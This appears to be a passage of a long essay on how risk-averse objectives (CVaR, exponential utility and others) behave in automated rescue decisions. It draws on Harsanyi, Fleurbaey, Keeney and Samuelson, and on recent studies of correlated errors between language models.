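
CE_β(kX) = k × CE_kβ(X)

so multiplying the outcomes by ten has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by ten. That makes no difference only when β is zero or infinite. An objective that meets all the conditions and is scale-invariant must therefore be risk-neutral or look only at the worst case. The worst-case rule would save one person for certain rather than take a 99.9% chance of saving three million. Easwaran constructs a gentler version, which gives the worst outcome priority over all others but still prefers an option that improves some other outcome and worsens none. It would make the same choice here.

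### Which condition to give up

The result depends on cash invariance. Kupper and Schachermayer also prove a theorem without it. If the certainty equivalent is continuous, strictly increasing, law-invariant and time-consistent, and meets one further technical condition, it must come from maximising the average of some utility function, which can be any continuous, strictly increasing curve. The square root is one such function, and it gives a scale-invariant certainty equivalent, under which Accident 2 is worth 0.75 lives and the version with 30 people is worth 7.5.

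The drawback is that a square-root centre becomes less cautious as its total grows, so its choices depend on when the count starts. Somebody has to decide whether to count from today, from the start of this year or from the service's first rescue. The square root is also undefined for a negative total, which can arise if the objective subtracts costs.

CVaR is cash-invariant and scale-invariant but not time-consistent. The same is true of every other objective that fits Yaari's formula, except the average and the extreme cases. A designer who chooses one of these time-inconsistent objectives must either make the agent remember its original plan or accept that it will sometimes abandon that plan.

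Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that the theorem holds even with only two periods, so shortening the horizon doesn't avoid it. They suggest relaxing law invariance so that the value of a gamble may also depend on when information about it arrives. This allows many more objectives, including CVaR applied at each step, which is time-consistent and scale-invariant.

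The timing of news can then change who gets rescued. At α = 0.75, Accident 2 is worth 1 life if the result arrives all at once. Suppose instead that a radio message halfway through the mission will move the chance of success to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. The overall chance is still 50%, and nobody can act on the message. Under step-by-step CVaR, the mission is worth 2.2 lives after good news and zero after bad news, so it is worth 0.73 lives at the start. The centre now strictly prefers Accident 1. Beiglböck and colleagues consider this sensitivity to timing natural in a model where information arrives gradually. It is easier to accept for an investor, who may need to know early, than for people waiting to be rescued.

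The table compares the three main objectives, each applied to the undiscounted total, with α strictly between 0 and 1 and β positive and finite.

| Property | Expected return | CVaR | Exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values sure outcomes linearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can prefer a sure rescue with a lower average | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same choice when every outcome is ten times as large | Yes | Yes | No |
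| Same choice when every outcome rises by the same amount | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time-consistent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Improving any possible outcome raises the score | Yes | No | Yes |

Exponential utility's lack of scale invariance matters little for a centre whose accidents all involve a handful of people, because the stakes don't vary much. But if a system handles both car crashes and earthquakes, probably no single β will seem right at both scales. CVaR or a smoother set of weights would suit that system better, provided its designers can specify how long the agent should stick to its plan.

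### Wrap the whole sum

Real objectives also include costs. Thoma gives the example of a robot nurse that must weigh the chance of saving a life against the cost of calling a human nurse. The designer has to decide whether to apply the risk measure to lives alone or to lives and costs together.

The safe rule is to combine lives and costs into a single total with fixed weights, then apply the risk measure to that total. In Dyer and Sarin's terms, the designer fully specifies the value function v before applying the utility function u to it.

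Suppose the designer prices a life at $1 million, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, and sets β at 0.1 per life. If the exponential curve applies to lives alone and the objective then subtracts the cost, the score is

(1 − e^(−0.1 × lives))/0.1 − cost in millions of dollars

The centre would pay up to $952,000 to save the first person, $350,000 to save the eleventh and $47,000 to save the thirty-first, even when every rescue is certain to succeed, so it no longer values lives linearly. If the curve instead applies to lives minus cost, the centre will pay up to $1 million for each person, however many it has already saved.

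A designer could try to avoid the problem by converting the risky number of lives into its certainty equivalent before subtracting the average cost. This keeps the exchange rate constant for sure outcomes. When the cost is known in advance, it even gives the same score as wrapping the whole sum, for both CVaR and exponential utility, because both are cash-invariant. But it can go badly wrong when the cost is uncertain. Consider two plans at α = 0.5:

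- Plan A has an even chance of saving one person at no cost or three people at a cost of $1.9 million. Its total is worth either 1 life or 1.1.
- Plan B is certain to save two people at a cost of $1.05 million. Its total is worth 0.95 lives.

Plan A has the higher total in every outcome, so the centre's own valuation always ranks it above Plan B. But applying CVaR to lives alone gives Plan A a score of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and Plan B a score of 2 − 1.05 = 0.95, so the centre chooses Plan B. Applying CVaR to the total gives Plan A a score of 1 and Plan B a score of 0.95, so the centre chooses Plan A.

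The rule makes the centre as cautious about money as it is about lives, which some designers will dislike. It will treat a gamble over $3 million just like a gamble over three lives. A public body that can absorb financial losses may want to be neutral about money and cautious only about deaths. But if it combines those attitudes with a fixed price per life, it will sometimes choose as badly as in the example above.

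β has a unit, which Raskin and Cochran recommend always writing next to the number, so the designer must also convert β to the units of the total. At $1 million per life, a β of 0.1 per life becomes 0.0000001 per dollar. If someone later raises the price of a life to $10 million but keeps the same β per dollar, the equivalent β per life rises to 1, and the centre switches from Accident 2 to Accident 1. Under CVaR, the same change would affect only trade-offs between lives and money.

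## What does risk aversion over total deaths do to each person's own risk?

An objective based on the total number of deaths does not depend on how the risk is divided among people. Suppose a centre must evacuate a town of 1,000. Under option A, everyone leaves by road, and each person independently has a 1% chance of dying. Under option B, everyone leaves on one ship, which has a 0.9% chance of sinking and killing all 1,000.

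The ship is safer for every person in the town and has fewer expected deaths, 9 against 10 by road. But a centre that minimises average deaths in the worst 10% of cases chooses the road, where those cases average 15.8 deaths. By ship they average 90, because all 1,000 people die in 0.9% of cases and nobody dies in the other 9.1%. The centre would still choose the road if each person's risk there rose to 7%, nearly eight times the risk on the ship.

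Other forms of caution also lead the centre to choose the road. With squared probabilities, the ship is as bad as about 18 certain deaths and the road as bad as about 12. With exponential utility, the centre switches to the road once β passes about 0.0002 per death. At β = 0.481, the value that made the centre indifferent between the two accidents, the ship is as bad as 990 certain deaths, so the centre would rather give each person an independent 90% chance of dying than choose the ship.

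Nobody in the town could agree with this choice out of personal caution. Each person will either live or die, so anyone who wants to live prefers a 0.9% risk of dying to a 1% risk, however cautious they are.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The ex ante Pareto principle holds that if an option gives every person better prospects, society should prefer it. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows the outcome.) In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi combined this principle with expected utility theory. As Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, state the result, it has two premises:

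- Every individual, and the observer who chooses for society, maximises expected utility.
- Whenever all the individuals prefer one option to another, so does the observer.

The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. If each person's utility is 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, and everyone has the same weight, that sum is the number of survivors, so the observer must minimise expected deaths. A curved function of total deaths isn't such a sum, because it makes the badness of one person's death depend on how many others die.

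A centre with exponential utility satisfies the first premise and breaks the second. CVaR also breaks the second, and it breaks the first because it isn't the average of any utility function. Giving up expected utility for society doesn't remove the conflict. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, describes a stronger version of the theorem that replaces expected utility with statewise dominance, the rule that an option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world. CVaR satisfies that rule, so it must violate the Pareto principle.

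The rescue centre from the first section can break the principle too, if it commits to always going to Accident 1 before anyone knows who will be where and each of the four people is equally likely to end up in any of the four positions. That rule gives each of them a 25% chance of survival, while always going to Accident 2 gives each of them 37.5%, so all four would vote for the gamble at Accident 2. Once the accidents have happened, the principle no longer applies, because the person at Accident 1 and the three at Accident 2 want different things.

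### Is the Pareto principle right?

Cibinel gives an example in which the principle causes trouble for almost everyone. Two people are ill. One medicine will completely cure one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and do nothing for the other, so their welfare will be either 10 and 0 or 0 and 10. Another medicine will partly cure both, leaving each at 5.

If both patients like risk, they prefer the coin toss to 5 each, and the Pareto principle makes it the better policy. For the coin toss to be better, at least one of its outcomes must be better than 5 each. Its two outcomes differ only in who gets the 10, so an impartial judge must rank them equally, and both must be better than 5 each. If both patients dislike risk, the same reasoning makes 5 each better than 10 and 0. The patients' attitudes to risk therefore change the ranking of the outcomes, even though each patient's welfare in those outcomes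 stays the same.

Cibinel concludes that the Pareto principle, dominance and impartiality are together incompatible with welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters in judging outcomes. Cibinel assumes that liking and disliking risk can both be rational. The argument covers only cases where everyone is rational and has the same evidence, because overruling people is hardest to justify in those cases.

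A risk-neutral objective can also break the Pareto principle. If the partial cure left each patient at 4.9, two cautious patients might both choose it, but a centre that maximises expected total welfare would toss the coin, because that gives an expected total of 10 instead of 9.8. The evacuation is still harder to defend, because there the centre overrules everyone, whatever their attitude to risk.

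Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, rejects the full principle for a different reason. Two risk-neutral patients would be indifferent between the medicines only because neither knows who will lose the toss, although an observer already knows that somebody will end up with nothing. Fleurbaey argues that what people would want if they were informed deserves more respect, and that the worse-off patient's informed wish should come first.

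Fleurbaey keeps the weaker principle that society should follow a preference everyone has when they are all certain to share the same fate. Risk aversion over total welfare can violate even this principle. Suppose one treatment gives everyone three more years of life, another has an even chance of giving everyone eight years or none, and each person cares only about their expected years. Everyone prefers the gamble, but a centre that applies CVaR at α = 0.5 to the total chooses the certain three years.

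Fleurbaey proves that this weaker principle, combined with dominance and the rule that a certain gain for everyone is an improvement, leads to a criterion called the expected equally-distributed equivalent. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. The planner then averages those levels across the outcomes. One version is

score = E[φ⁻¹((1/n) × Σ φ(uᵢ))]

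where uᵢ is person i's well-being, n is the number of people, and a concave φ expresses aversion to inequality. The proof replaces each outcome with its equal equivalent, which dominance permits. Everybody then faces the same gamble, and the planner can follow their shared preference.

If φ is the square root and well-being is 1 for the living and 0 for the dead, an outcome's equal equivalent is the square of the fraction who survive. The road scores 0.980 and the ship 0.991. The ship would still score higher than the road if its chance of sinking were 1.5%, even though every passenger would then be safer on the road. So Fleurbaey's criterion also violates the full Pareto principle, but in the opposite direction from the cautious centre. It favours the shared danger of the ship because the road will almost certainly leave some people dead and the rest alive.

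A drawback of the criterion is that whether one group should take a risk can depend on how well off unaffected people are, including people who have already died. Suppose a group may take any equal risk that all its members want, as long as everyone else's position is certain and unchanged. Fleurbaey shows that this rule and dominance together eliminate inequality aversion and leave only a weighted sum of expected utilities. Fleurbaey calls this a serious challenge, but replies that it isn't absurd to worry about a gamble that might leave future generations worse off than their ancestors.

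### Who bears the risk

In the evacuation, the cautious choice adds one expected death. Risk aversion over total deaths still conflicts with fairness even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, shows that anyone who wants to balance risks fairly between people must be risk-seeking about the number of deaths.

For example, if one of two workers takes a 20% risk of death and the other takes none, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if each worker takes an independent 10% risk.

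| | One worker takes 20% | Each worker takes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 80% | 81% |
| One dies | 20% | 18% |
| Both die | 0% | 1% |

Someone who prefers to share the risk must accept a higher chance of two deaths in return for a higher chance of none. A centre that is averse to catastrophes, which here means two deaths, has to put the whole risk on one worker.

The same attitude can favour certain death for a few people. If 100 people each face an independent 1% risk, one person dies on average, but the worst 10% of cases average three deaths. A centre using CVaR at α = 0.1 would let two people die for certain to spare the group that risk.

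Keeney's proof requires independent risks. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* argues that this limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes, and extends the analysis to dependent risks. Dependence can remove the conflict. If the two workers draw lots for the dangerous job, each has a 10% chance of dying and they can never both die. However, a centre that looks only at total deaths has no reason to hold the draw, because the chance of one death is 20% whether it draws lots or always sends the same worker.

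Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, separates the concerns at work here. Suppose three people drink raw milk and the expected number of deaths is one. The danger may be shared, with a one-third chance that all three die. It may be scattered, so that exactly one dies and each is equally likely to be the victim. Or it may be focused, so that one known person is certain to die.

| What the planner wants to reduce | Ranking, best first |
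|---|---|
| Catastrophes | Scattered and focused tie, then shared |
| Inequality in the final outcome | Shared, then scattered and focused tie |
| Inequality in people's chances | Shared and scattered tie, then focused |
| The uncertainty each person faces | Focused, then shared and scattered tie |

Risk aversion over total deaths reflects only the concern about catastrophes. If one person will die, it treats giving everyone an equal chance of dying as no better than the certain death of, say, the oldest person. Bovens doesn't think any one concern should always take priority. Risk concentrated on a few people seems worst in food safety, but if base-jumpers and urban cyclists die in equal numbers, a city may reasonably protect the cyclists first, because the base-jumpers chose a much higher risk.

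A planner may not always have to choose between these concerns. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, find that when every outcome is life or death, a planner has more ways to respect both people's prospects and the final distribution than in the general case. But to do so, the planner needs to know each person's risk, which the total number of deaths doesn't show.

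### What a disaster destroys besides lives

The best argument for avoiding mass deaths is that they destroy more than the same number of scattered deaths would. When a whole town dies, its families, schools and local government go too, along with whatever its people knew and hadn't passed on. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein argues that losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

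This is a claim about how bad an outcome is, and it would be just as true if the outcome were certain. A designer can test for it by asking whether preventing the certain destruction of a town of 1,000 is worth more than preventing 1,000 certain deaths scattered across a country. If the designer answers yes, their value function should include that difference. The risk parameter can't express it, because α and β don't affect choices between certain outcomes.

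In the evacuation, the designer could count the destruction of the town as K additional deaths. The ship's expected loss becomes 9 + 0.009K, which exceeds the road's 10 when K is above about 111. A risk-neutral centre would then choose the road, while still counting each life equally. This choice need not violate the Pareto principle, because the ship worsens the prospects of the relatives, neighbours and later generations who would suffer from the loss of the town. Fleurbaey similarly suspects that avoiding catastrophes appeals to people mainly because a catastrophe for one generation could threaten the next.

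When a designer can't list everything a disaster would destroy, raising the risk parameter as a rough substitute can lead to the wrong choice. The economist Thomas Schelling gives an example, which Rheinberger and Treich also discuss. A family of four must fly, and one of four aircraft has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. Each person has a 75% chance of survival whether they travel together or separately. If they split up, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve, whereas if they stay together, either all of them die or none do. Schelling thinks they should fly together.

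A centre that is cautious about total deaths would split the family up, since it prefers one certain death to a 25% chance of four. It would also put the US president and vice-president on different planes. The government does this too, because losing both would leave the country without its two leaders. A centre that instead counted bereavement and the loss of leadership separately could put the family on one plane and the leaders on two.

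### What people choose

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies of choices between risks to other people's lives and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Of the 19 results they list, 13 favour accepting the more catastrophic option, three favour avoiding it and three are mixed. These results weaken a designer's argument that the public wants catastrophe aversion, but the choices were necessarily hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 people.

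In 1995, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground were worse in one accident or in separate accidents. 20% said one accident was worse, and 67% said separate accidents were. 23% preferred to spend a safety budget on preventing large accidents. In an earlier study by Slovic and colleagues, more than 70% of several hundred students chose to reduce single-death accidents rather than accidents that killed 300.

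A later study contradicted the clearest evidence on the other side. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton and colleagues (1982) asked 118 people whether society should let one unidentified person die for certain or expose 100 people to an independent 1% risk of death each. Of the 118, 100 approved of the certain death. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

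Keller and Sarin also described 100 islanders who needed a scarce serum. Giving everyone a low dose left each islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners left them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. All but one of the 53 subjects chose equal doses, the more catastrophic option in the technical sense. But the standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference hardly anyone would notice. Subjects' choices also matched their judgments of which option was fairer almost perfectly, so this result is much better evidence about fairness than about catastrophes.

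Attitudes to catastrophe also depend on the type of hazard. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion when they asked about nuclear accidents, and Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. Some of Rheinberger's subjects explained that they would blame the planner for many small accidents but consider rare large ones bad luck. A single risk parameter for all hazards couldn't match both sets of answers.

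Officials may be more averse to catastrophes than the people they serve. Hubert and colleagues found strong aversion among 22 senior French administrators, though they were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. In Sweden, Carlsson and colleagues found that the public preferred to prevent frequent single-death accidents. About 40% of administrators shared this preference, about 40% had the opposite one, and the remaining 20% were indifferent. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, notes that many government agencies give large accidents extra weight to reflect public opinion, without evidence that the public wants this.

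Even a clear majority for one option may not reflect people's attitude to the number of deaths. In 2001, Druckman repeated the epidemic question from the first section and found that the wording had the same effect. When the question mentioned both lives saved and deaths, 43% chose the certain result, about halfway between the shares for the versions that mentioned only one. *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* found that people leaned towards risky options in emergencies, but that their willingness to save one more person did not fall significantly as the number in danger rose. Most of them treated the bad outcome as less likely than they had been told, so they may have gambled for that reason and not because they cared less about each additional life.

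## Should a system that makes many decisions be risk-averse in each one?

A human coordinator may have to make a choice like the one between the two accidents once in a career. Software that runs every rescue centre in a country would make it many times, and its designer settles all of those choices together. Thoma therefore repeats the choice 100 times, assuming that the accidents are independent. Always taking the sure rescue saves exactly 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average. Gambling saves fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the gambles succeed. The chance of that is about 0.04%, which is within Thoma's bound of 0.5%.

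The total over 100 rescues is more uncertain than the result of one, with a standard deviation of 15 lives instead of 1.5. But the average advantage of gambling grows faster, from half a life to 50, because it increases in proportion to the number of decisions, while the standard deviation increases only with the square root of that number.

Thoma's other example is a self-driving car that approaches someone stumbling beside the road while another car comes up behind in the next lane. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing the two people in the other car. Thoma expects many people to stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people, although this raises expected deaths from 0.002 to 0.003. Over 100,000 independent encounters, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, with about a 0.1% chance of killing fewer than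 250. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

Thoma considers risk aversion reasonable in a single choice but unreasonable across a series of choices. The right attitude to risk therefore depends on whether the software acts for one user or for whoever controls all the choices.

### One decision or the total

A designer can apply the same objective to each decision or to the total, and these two approaches can lead to opposite choices. In the table, the sure rescue saves 1 life in a single choice and 100 over the series.

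| Objective | Value of one gamble | Value of 100 gambles | Fewest decisions at which gambling wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1.5 | 150 | 1 |
| Square-root utility, counting from zero | 0.75 | 149.6 | 2 |
| Squared probabilities | 0.75 | 141.5 | 3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0 | 123.7 | 28 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.5 | 0.98 | 98.3 | Never |

Under CVaR at α = 0.1, a single gamble has a value of zero, but 100 gambles rank far above 100 sure rescues. Under exponential utility, the ranking is the same for 100 gambles as for one, because the certainty equivalent of a sum of independent gambles is the sum of their certainty equivalents. If one gamble is worth 0.983 lives, 100 are worth 98.3.

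A designer can easily make this choice without noticing, because it depends on what they count as one run of the task. If a run is one mission, an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 takes the sure rescue every time, and over 100 missions the service saves 50 fewer people on average than it could. If a run is a year with 100 missions, gambling gives the higher CVaR at the same α.

The lane choice behaves differently because the dangers are rare. The worst 10% of encounters include every death under either option, so CVaR at α = 0.1 ranks the options by their average deaths, and the car changes lanes even when the objective covers a single encounter. In that case, it stays in lane only if α is below 0.002. If the objective covers all 100,000 encounters, the car changes lanes even at α = 0.001, because the worst cases average about 270 deaths if it changes lanes and 360 if it stays. With exponential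 utility, the car stays in lane when β is above 0.693 per death, however many encounters there are.

### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Samuelson describes offering some lunch colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused but offered to take 100 such bets. The bet has the same structure as the rescue choice, where going to Accident 2 saves either two more people than the sure rescue or one fewer, so the chance of losing money over 100 bets is the same 0.04%.

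Samuelson thought the colleague was making a mistake. He proved that anyone who maximises expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, must also refuse the series. Stefánsson sets out the proof in *Is risk aversion irrational?* by working backwards from the last bet. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, the colleague would refuse the hundredth. Knowing this, the colleague should treat the ninety-ninth as the last and refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

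The condition about wealth matters. Exponential utility meets it, but square-root utility doesn't, because it becomes less cautious as wealth grows. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) shows that accepting a long series of bets that would each be unacceptable alone is consistent with expected utility and quite common.

The proof also needs a dominance principle, which says that someone who would prefer not to add another bet, whatever the result of the first 99, must prefer 99 bets to 100. Stefánsson argues that a defender of risk aversion has good reason to reject this principle, so the proof can't show that risk aversion is irrational without assuming the point at issue. Chew and Epstein (1988), in *The Law of Large Numbers and the Attractiveness of Compound Gambles*, had already found that more general theories of preference allow a person to refuse a single gamble at every level of wealth but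 accept many of them.

The principle can fail under CVaR. Before any results are known, adding a hundredth gamble to the other 99 raises the CVaR at α = 0.1 by about 1.37 lives, more than a sure rescue would. Once the 99 results are known, the same gamble adds nothing to the CVaR. An agent that recalculates CVaR after each result will therefore choose the sure rescue in the last decision. If it foresees this, it has no later gamble to spread its risk over in the decision before, so it chooses the sure rescue there too, and likewise in every earlier decision. It saves 100 lives, although at the start the CVaR of gambling every time was 124.

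A designer can avoid this by fixing the policy in advance. Philosophers call sticking to the best overall plan "resolute choice", and much of the argument about the long run depends on it.

### How long is the long run?

Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, uses resolute choice to argue that Buchak's theory ends up recommending approximately the same choices as expected utility theory. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, extends the argument across different decisions and decision-makers. A disease agency may never face the same emergency twice, but its choice belongs to a long series of risky choices by agencies around the world. Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want every agency to choose the option with the higher expected value.

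Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves versions of this convergence but finds that it can come too late to matter. Suppose a donor can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. Under square-root utility, the donor would have to face this choice more than 2,540 times before gambling became the better policy, and under logarithmic utility, at least 5,060 times.

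For squared probabilities, Wilkinson gives a figure of 11, which must be a mistake. Eleven attempts cure nobody about 90% of the time, and by a normal approximation, the switch comes at roughly 320,000 attempts. The gamble's average advantage is only 1%, so it outweighs the spread of outcomes only after a very large number of attempts. The rescue gamble has a 50% advantage, which is why three attempts were enough.

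One very large decision can also outweigh a long series of small ones. Suppose a service that gambles on 100 ordinary rescues must also choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving 3,000. With CVaR at α = 0.1 on the total, the sure option scores about 1,124 and the gamble about 129, so the service would take the sure option in this case while still gambling on the ordinary rescues. Wilkinson argues that a theory's agreement with another in everyday cases is little reason to discard it if the two disagree about the most important cases.

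### Is it a fault never to switch?

A system using exponential utility with β = 0.5 rejects a policy that is 99.96% certain to save at least as many people as the alternative. More than half of the average inside the utility's logarithm comes from runs in which at most 18 of the 100 gambles succeed, which have a total probability of about 3 in 100 billion. It's hard to defend giving up 50 lives on average because of an event that rare, and no designer could know its probability accurately enough to base the decision on it.

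Exponential utility with a small β expresses very little caution, so Zhao is too quick to treat it as a case of extraordinary risk aversion. At β = 0.02, one gamble is worth 1.48 lives and 100 are worth 148, so the centre gambles in both cases. But someone who thinks it reasonable to be cautious in a single rescue and willing to gamble in a hundred can't express both attitudes with exponential utility and one β.

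But never switching has an advantage when many copies of a system decide separately. Separate decisions about independent gambles can combine into a total that is worse at every level of probability than another available total. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under mild continuity conditions, agents can be sure of avoiding this only if they all rank gambles by the same entropic certainty equivalent, or by the same weighted average of entropic certainty equivalents with different coefficients.

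CVaR doesn't have this form. Suppose two copies of a rescue program each use α = 0.6. One copy chooses between the two accidents and takes the sure rescue, because Accident 2 is worth only 0.5 lives. The other copy chooses between a separate accident just like Accident 2 and a larger operation. The operation has a fixed cost worth 1.1 lives, with a 25% chance of saving nobody, a 50% chance of saving three people and a 25% chance of saving six. It scores 0.65, so the copy chooses it.

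Together, the two copies save a net −0.1, 2.9 or 5.9 lives, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If both had taken their even chances of saving three lives, they would have saved 0, 3 or 6 with the same probabilities. Although each copy followed its objective correctly, together they wasted a tenth of a life for certain.

So never switching helps a designer who can't coordinate the copies, provided β suits the whole series of decisions. A β chosen by asking people about one rescue is likely to be far too large for the series. If the designer can set one policy for all the copies and evaluate the total, using CVaR can make the policy cautious about the total without making it cautious in each rescue.

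### Background risk

The other decisions can be of a different kind, or made by other agents. Economists use the term "background risk" for uncertainty that a choice can't affect. Suppose one centre has to make a single choice between the accidents, and the number of people the rest of the emergency services will save is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100. If the centre's objective is the CVaR of the national total at α = 0.1, going to Accident 2 adds about 1.48 lives, almost the full average of 1.5, whereas it adds nothing if the objective is the CVaR of the centre's own rescues.

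The centre prefers the gamble because it barely changes the spread of the total. The gamble's variance is 2.25, and adding that to a background variance of 10,000 raises the standard deviation from 100 to 100.01. In this example, a background standard deviation of about 4 lives is enough for the centre to prefer the gamble.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) prove in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that accepting a gamble with a positive average can raise the chance of ending up with at least any given total. This holds when the background risk, meaning the uncertainty in the rest of the total, is spread out enough and the probability of larger losses from it falls no faster than exponentially. Anyone who prefers more to less must then accept the gamble, whatever their risk attitude. For an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, background risk with a standard deviation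 of $200 is enough under the two thick-tailed distributions they consider.

The condition compares the width of the background's tail with 1/β, where β is the coefficient at which an agent with exponential utility would be indifferent to the gamble. For the rescue choice, β is 0.481, so the tail must be at least 2.08 lives wide. For a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, this requires a standard deviation of at least about 2.9 lives.

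This is consistent with the claim that an agent with exponential utility never switches. With tails that thick, an agent with β above 0.481 scores both options at minus infinity, so it cannot rank them. With a normal background, the agent's score is finite and the background cancels out of the comparison.

The theorem depends on the shape of the tail, and a real total can't fall below zero lives saved. But the weaker result for CVaR requires only that the background be independent of the decision and large compared with it. A centre that cares how many people survive in the country has little reason to be cautious about one small rescue.

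### Caring about one's own difference

An agent that ignores the background cares about the difference it makes rather than how things turn out overall. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that being risk-averse about that difference conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better.

One of their examples can be restated in terms of lives. A coin toss will decide whether other teams save ten people or nobody. A centre can either save ten people regardless of the toss, or save nobody on heads and 21 on tails.

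| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by other teams | 10 | 0 |
| Total if the centre saves ten either way | 20 | 10 |
| Total if the centre saves 21 on tails only | 10 | 21 |

The option in the last row is better, because it has the same chance of saving ten lives in total and otherwise saves 21 instead of 20. CVaR at α = 0.6 ranks it higher when applied to the total (11.8 lives against 11.7). The same measure ranks it lower when applied only to the centre's own rescues (3.5 against 10), so the centre chooses the worse option.

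Several agents with this attitude can do worse still. Greaves and colleagues describe two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each either save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take an even chance of saving four or nobody. The two gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If each harm is as bad as losing 0.1 lives, two cautious donors choose the safe option and achieve the equivalent of 3.8 lives saved between them. If both had gambled, they would have saved four for certain. Exponential utility doesn't prevent this, because the guarantee from Mu and colleagues covers only independent gambles.

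Greaves and colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong, and they consider whether people might justify it as a way to make their lives more meaningful. It's hard to see how that reason would justify building the attitude into a rescue centre, whose purpose is to get people out alive. Their criticism doesn't apply to caution about the total.

The boundary between an agent's own results and everyone else's is also unclear for software. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to make AI systems cautious about money and other resources, notes that "the AI" can mean one running instance or the weights that all instances share. An instance might value resources that go to other instances as much as its own, or not at all. The designer of a rescue system similarly has to decide how much each instance should value the lives that other instances save.

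### When the copies fail together

Most of the case for gambling in every decision depends on the gambles being independent. Zhao gives the extreme counterexample, in which a single toss settles all 100 of Samuelson's bets. The only possible results are then winning $20,000 and losing $10,000, and nobody who refused the single bet would accept that. In the rescue version, the centres save either 300 people or nobody, and CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 124 to 0. Exponential utility with β = 0.02 also now ranks the sure rescues higher, because the 100 linked gambles are worth only about 35 lives.

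The sure rescues can be the better policy even when the gambles are much more weakly linked. Suppose there is a small chance that a software flaw makes every gamble fail. Without the flaw, the gambles are independent and each succeeds slightly more than half the time, so that the overall average stays at 150 lives. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the CVaR of the total at α = 0.1 is about 64 lives. By this measure, the sure rescues are better once the chance of a flaw exceeds about 2%.

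Making more decisions doesn't eliminate the risk when the gambles' outcomes are positively correlated. If every pair of gambles has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average result never falls below √ρ times that of a single gamble. When the total is roughly normal and ρ is above about 0.036, a system using CVaR at α = 0.1 chooses the sure rescues however many decisions there are.

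An objective applied to each decision separately can't account for whether failures coincide, because each gamble has a 50% chance of success either way. To guard against shared failures, risk aversion has to apply to the total outcome across decisions.

Copies of one model are likely to share errors because they have the same weights and so tend to misjudge the same situation in the same way. The luck of each rescue, such as the weather or the state of a building, may still be independent. Recent measurements mostly compare different models, which should have less in common than copies do:

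- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of such questions. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
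- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong. On the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude shared, repeated runs of each model also tended to agree, with average consistency scores of about 0.85 and 0.78. The sample was small, and the overlap between the two families was not statistically significant.

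These figures can't be used directly in the rescue calculation, because they measure how often models choose the same wrong answer, while the calculation depends on how often they are wrong on the same occasions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a designer needs. It pairs repeated runs of two models and counts how often both give the same wrong answer, as a share of all pairings in which at least one is wrong. For rescues, the designer would drop the requirement that the wrong answers match, because how a rescue fails makes no difference to the people waiting.

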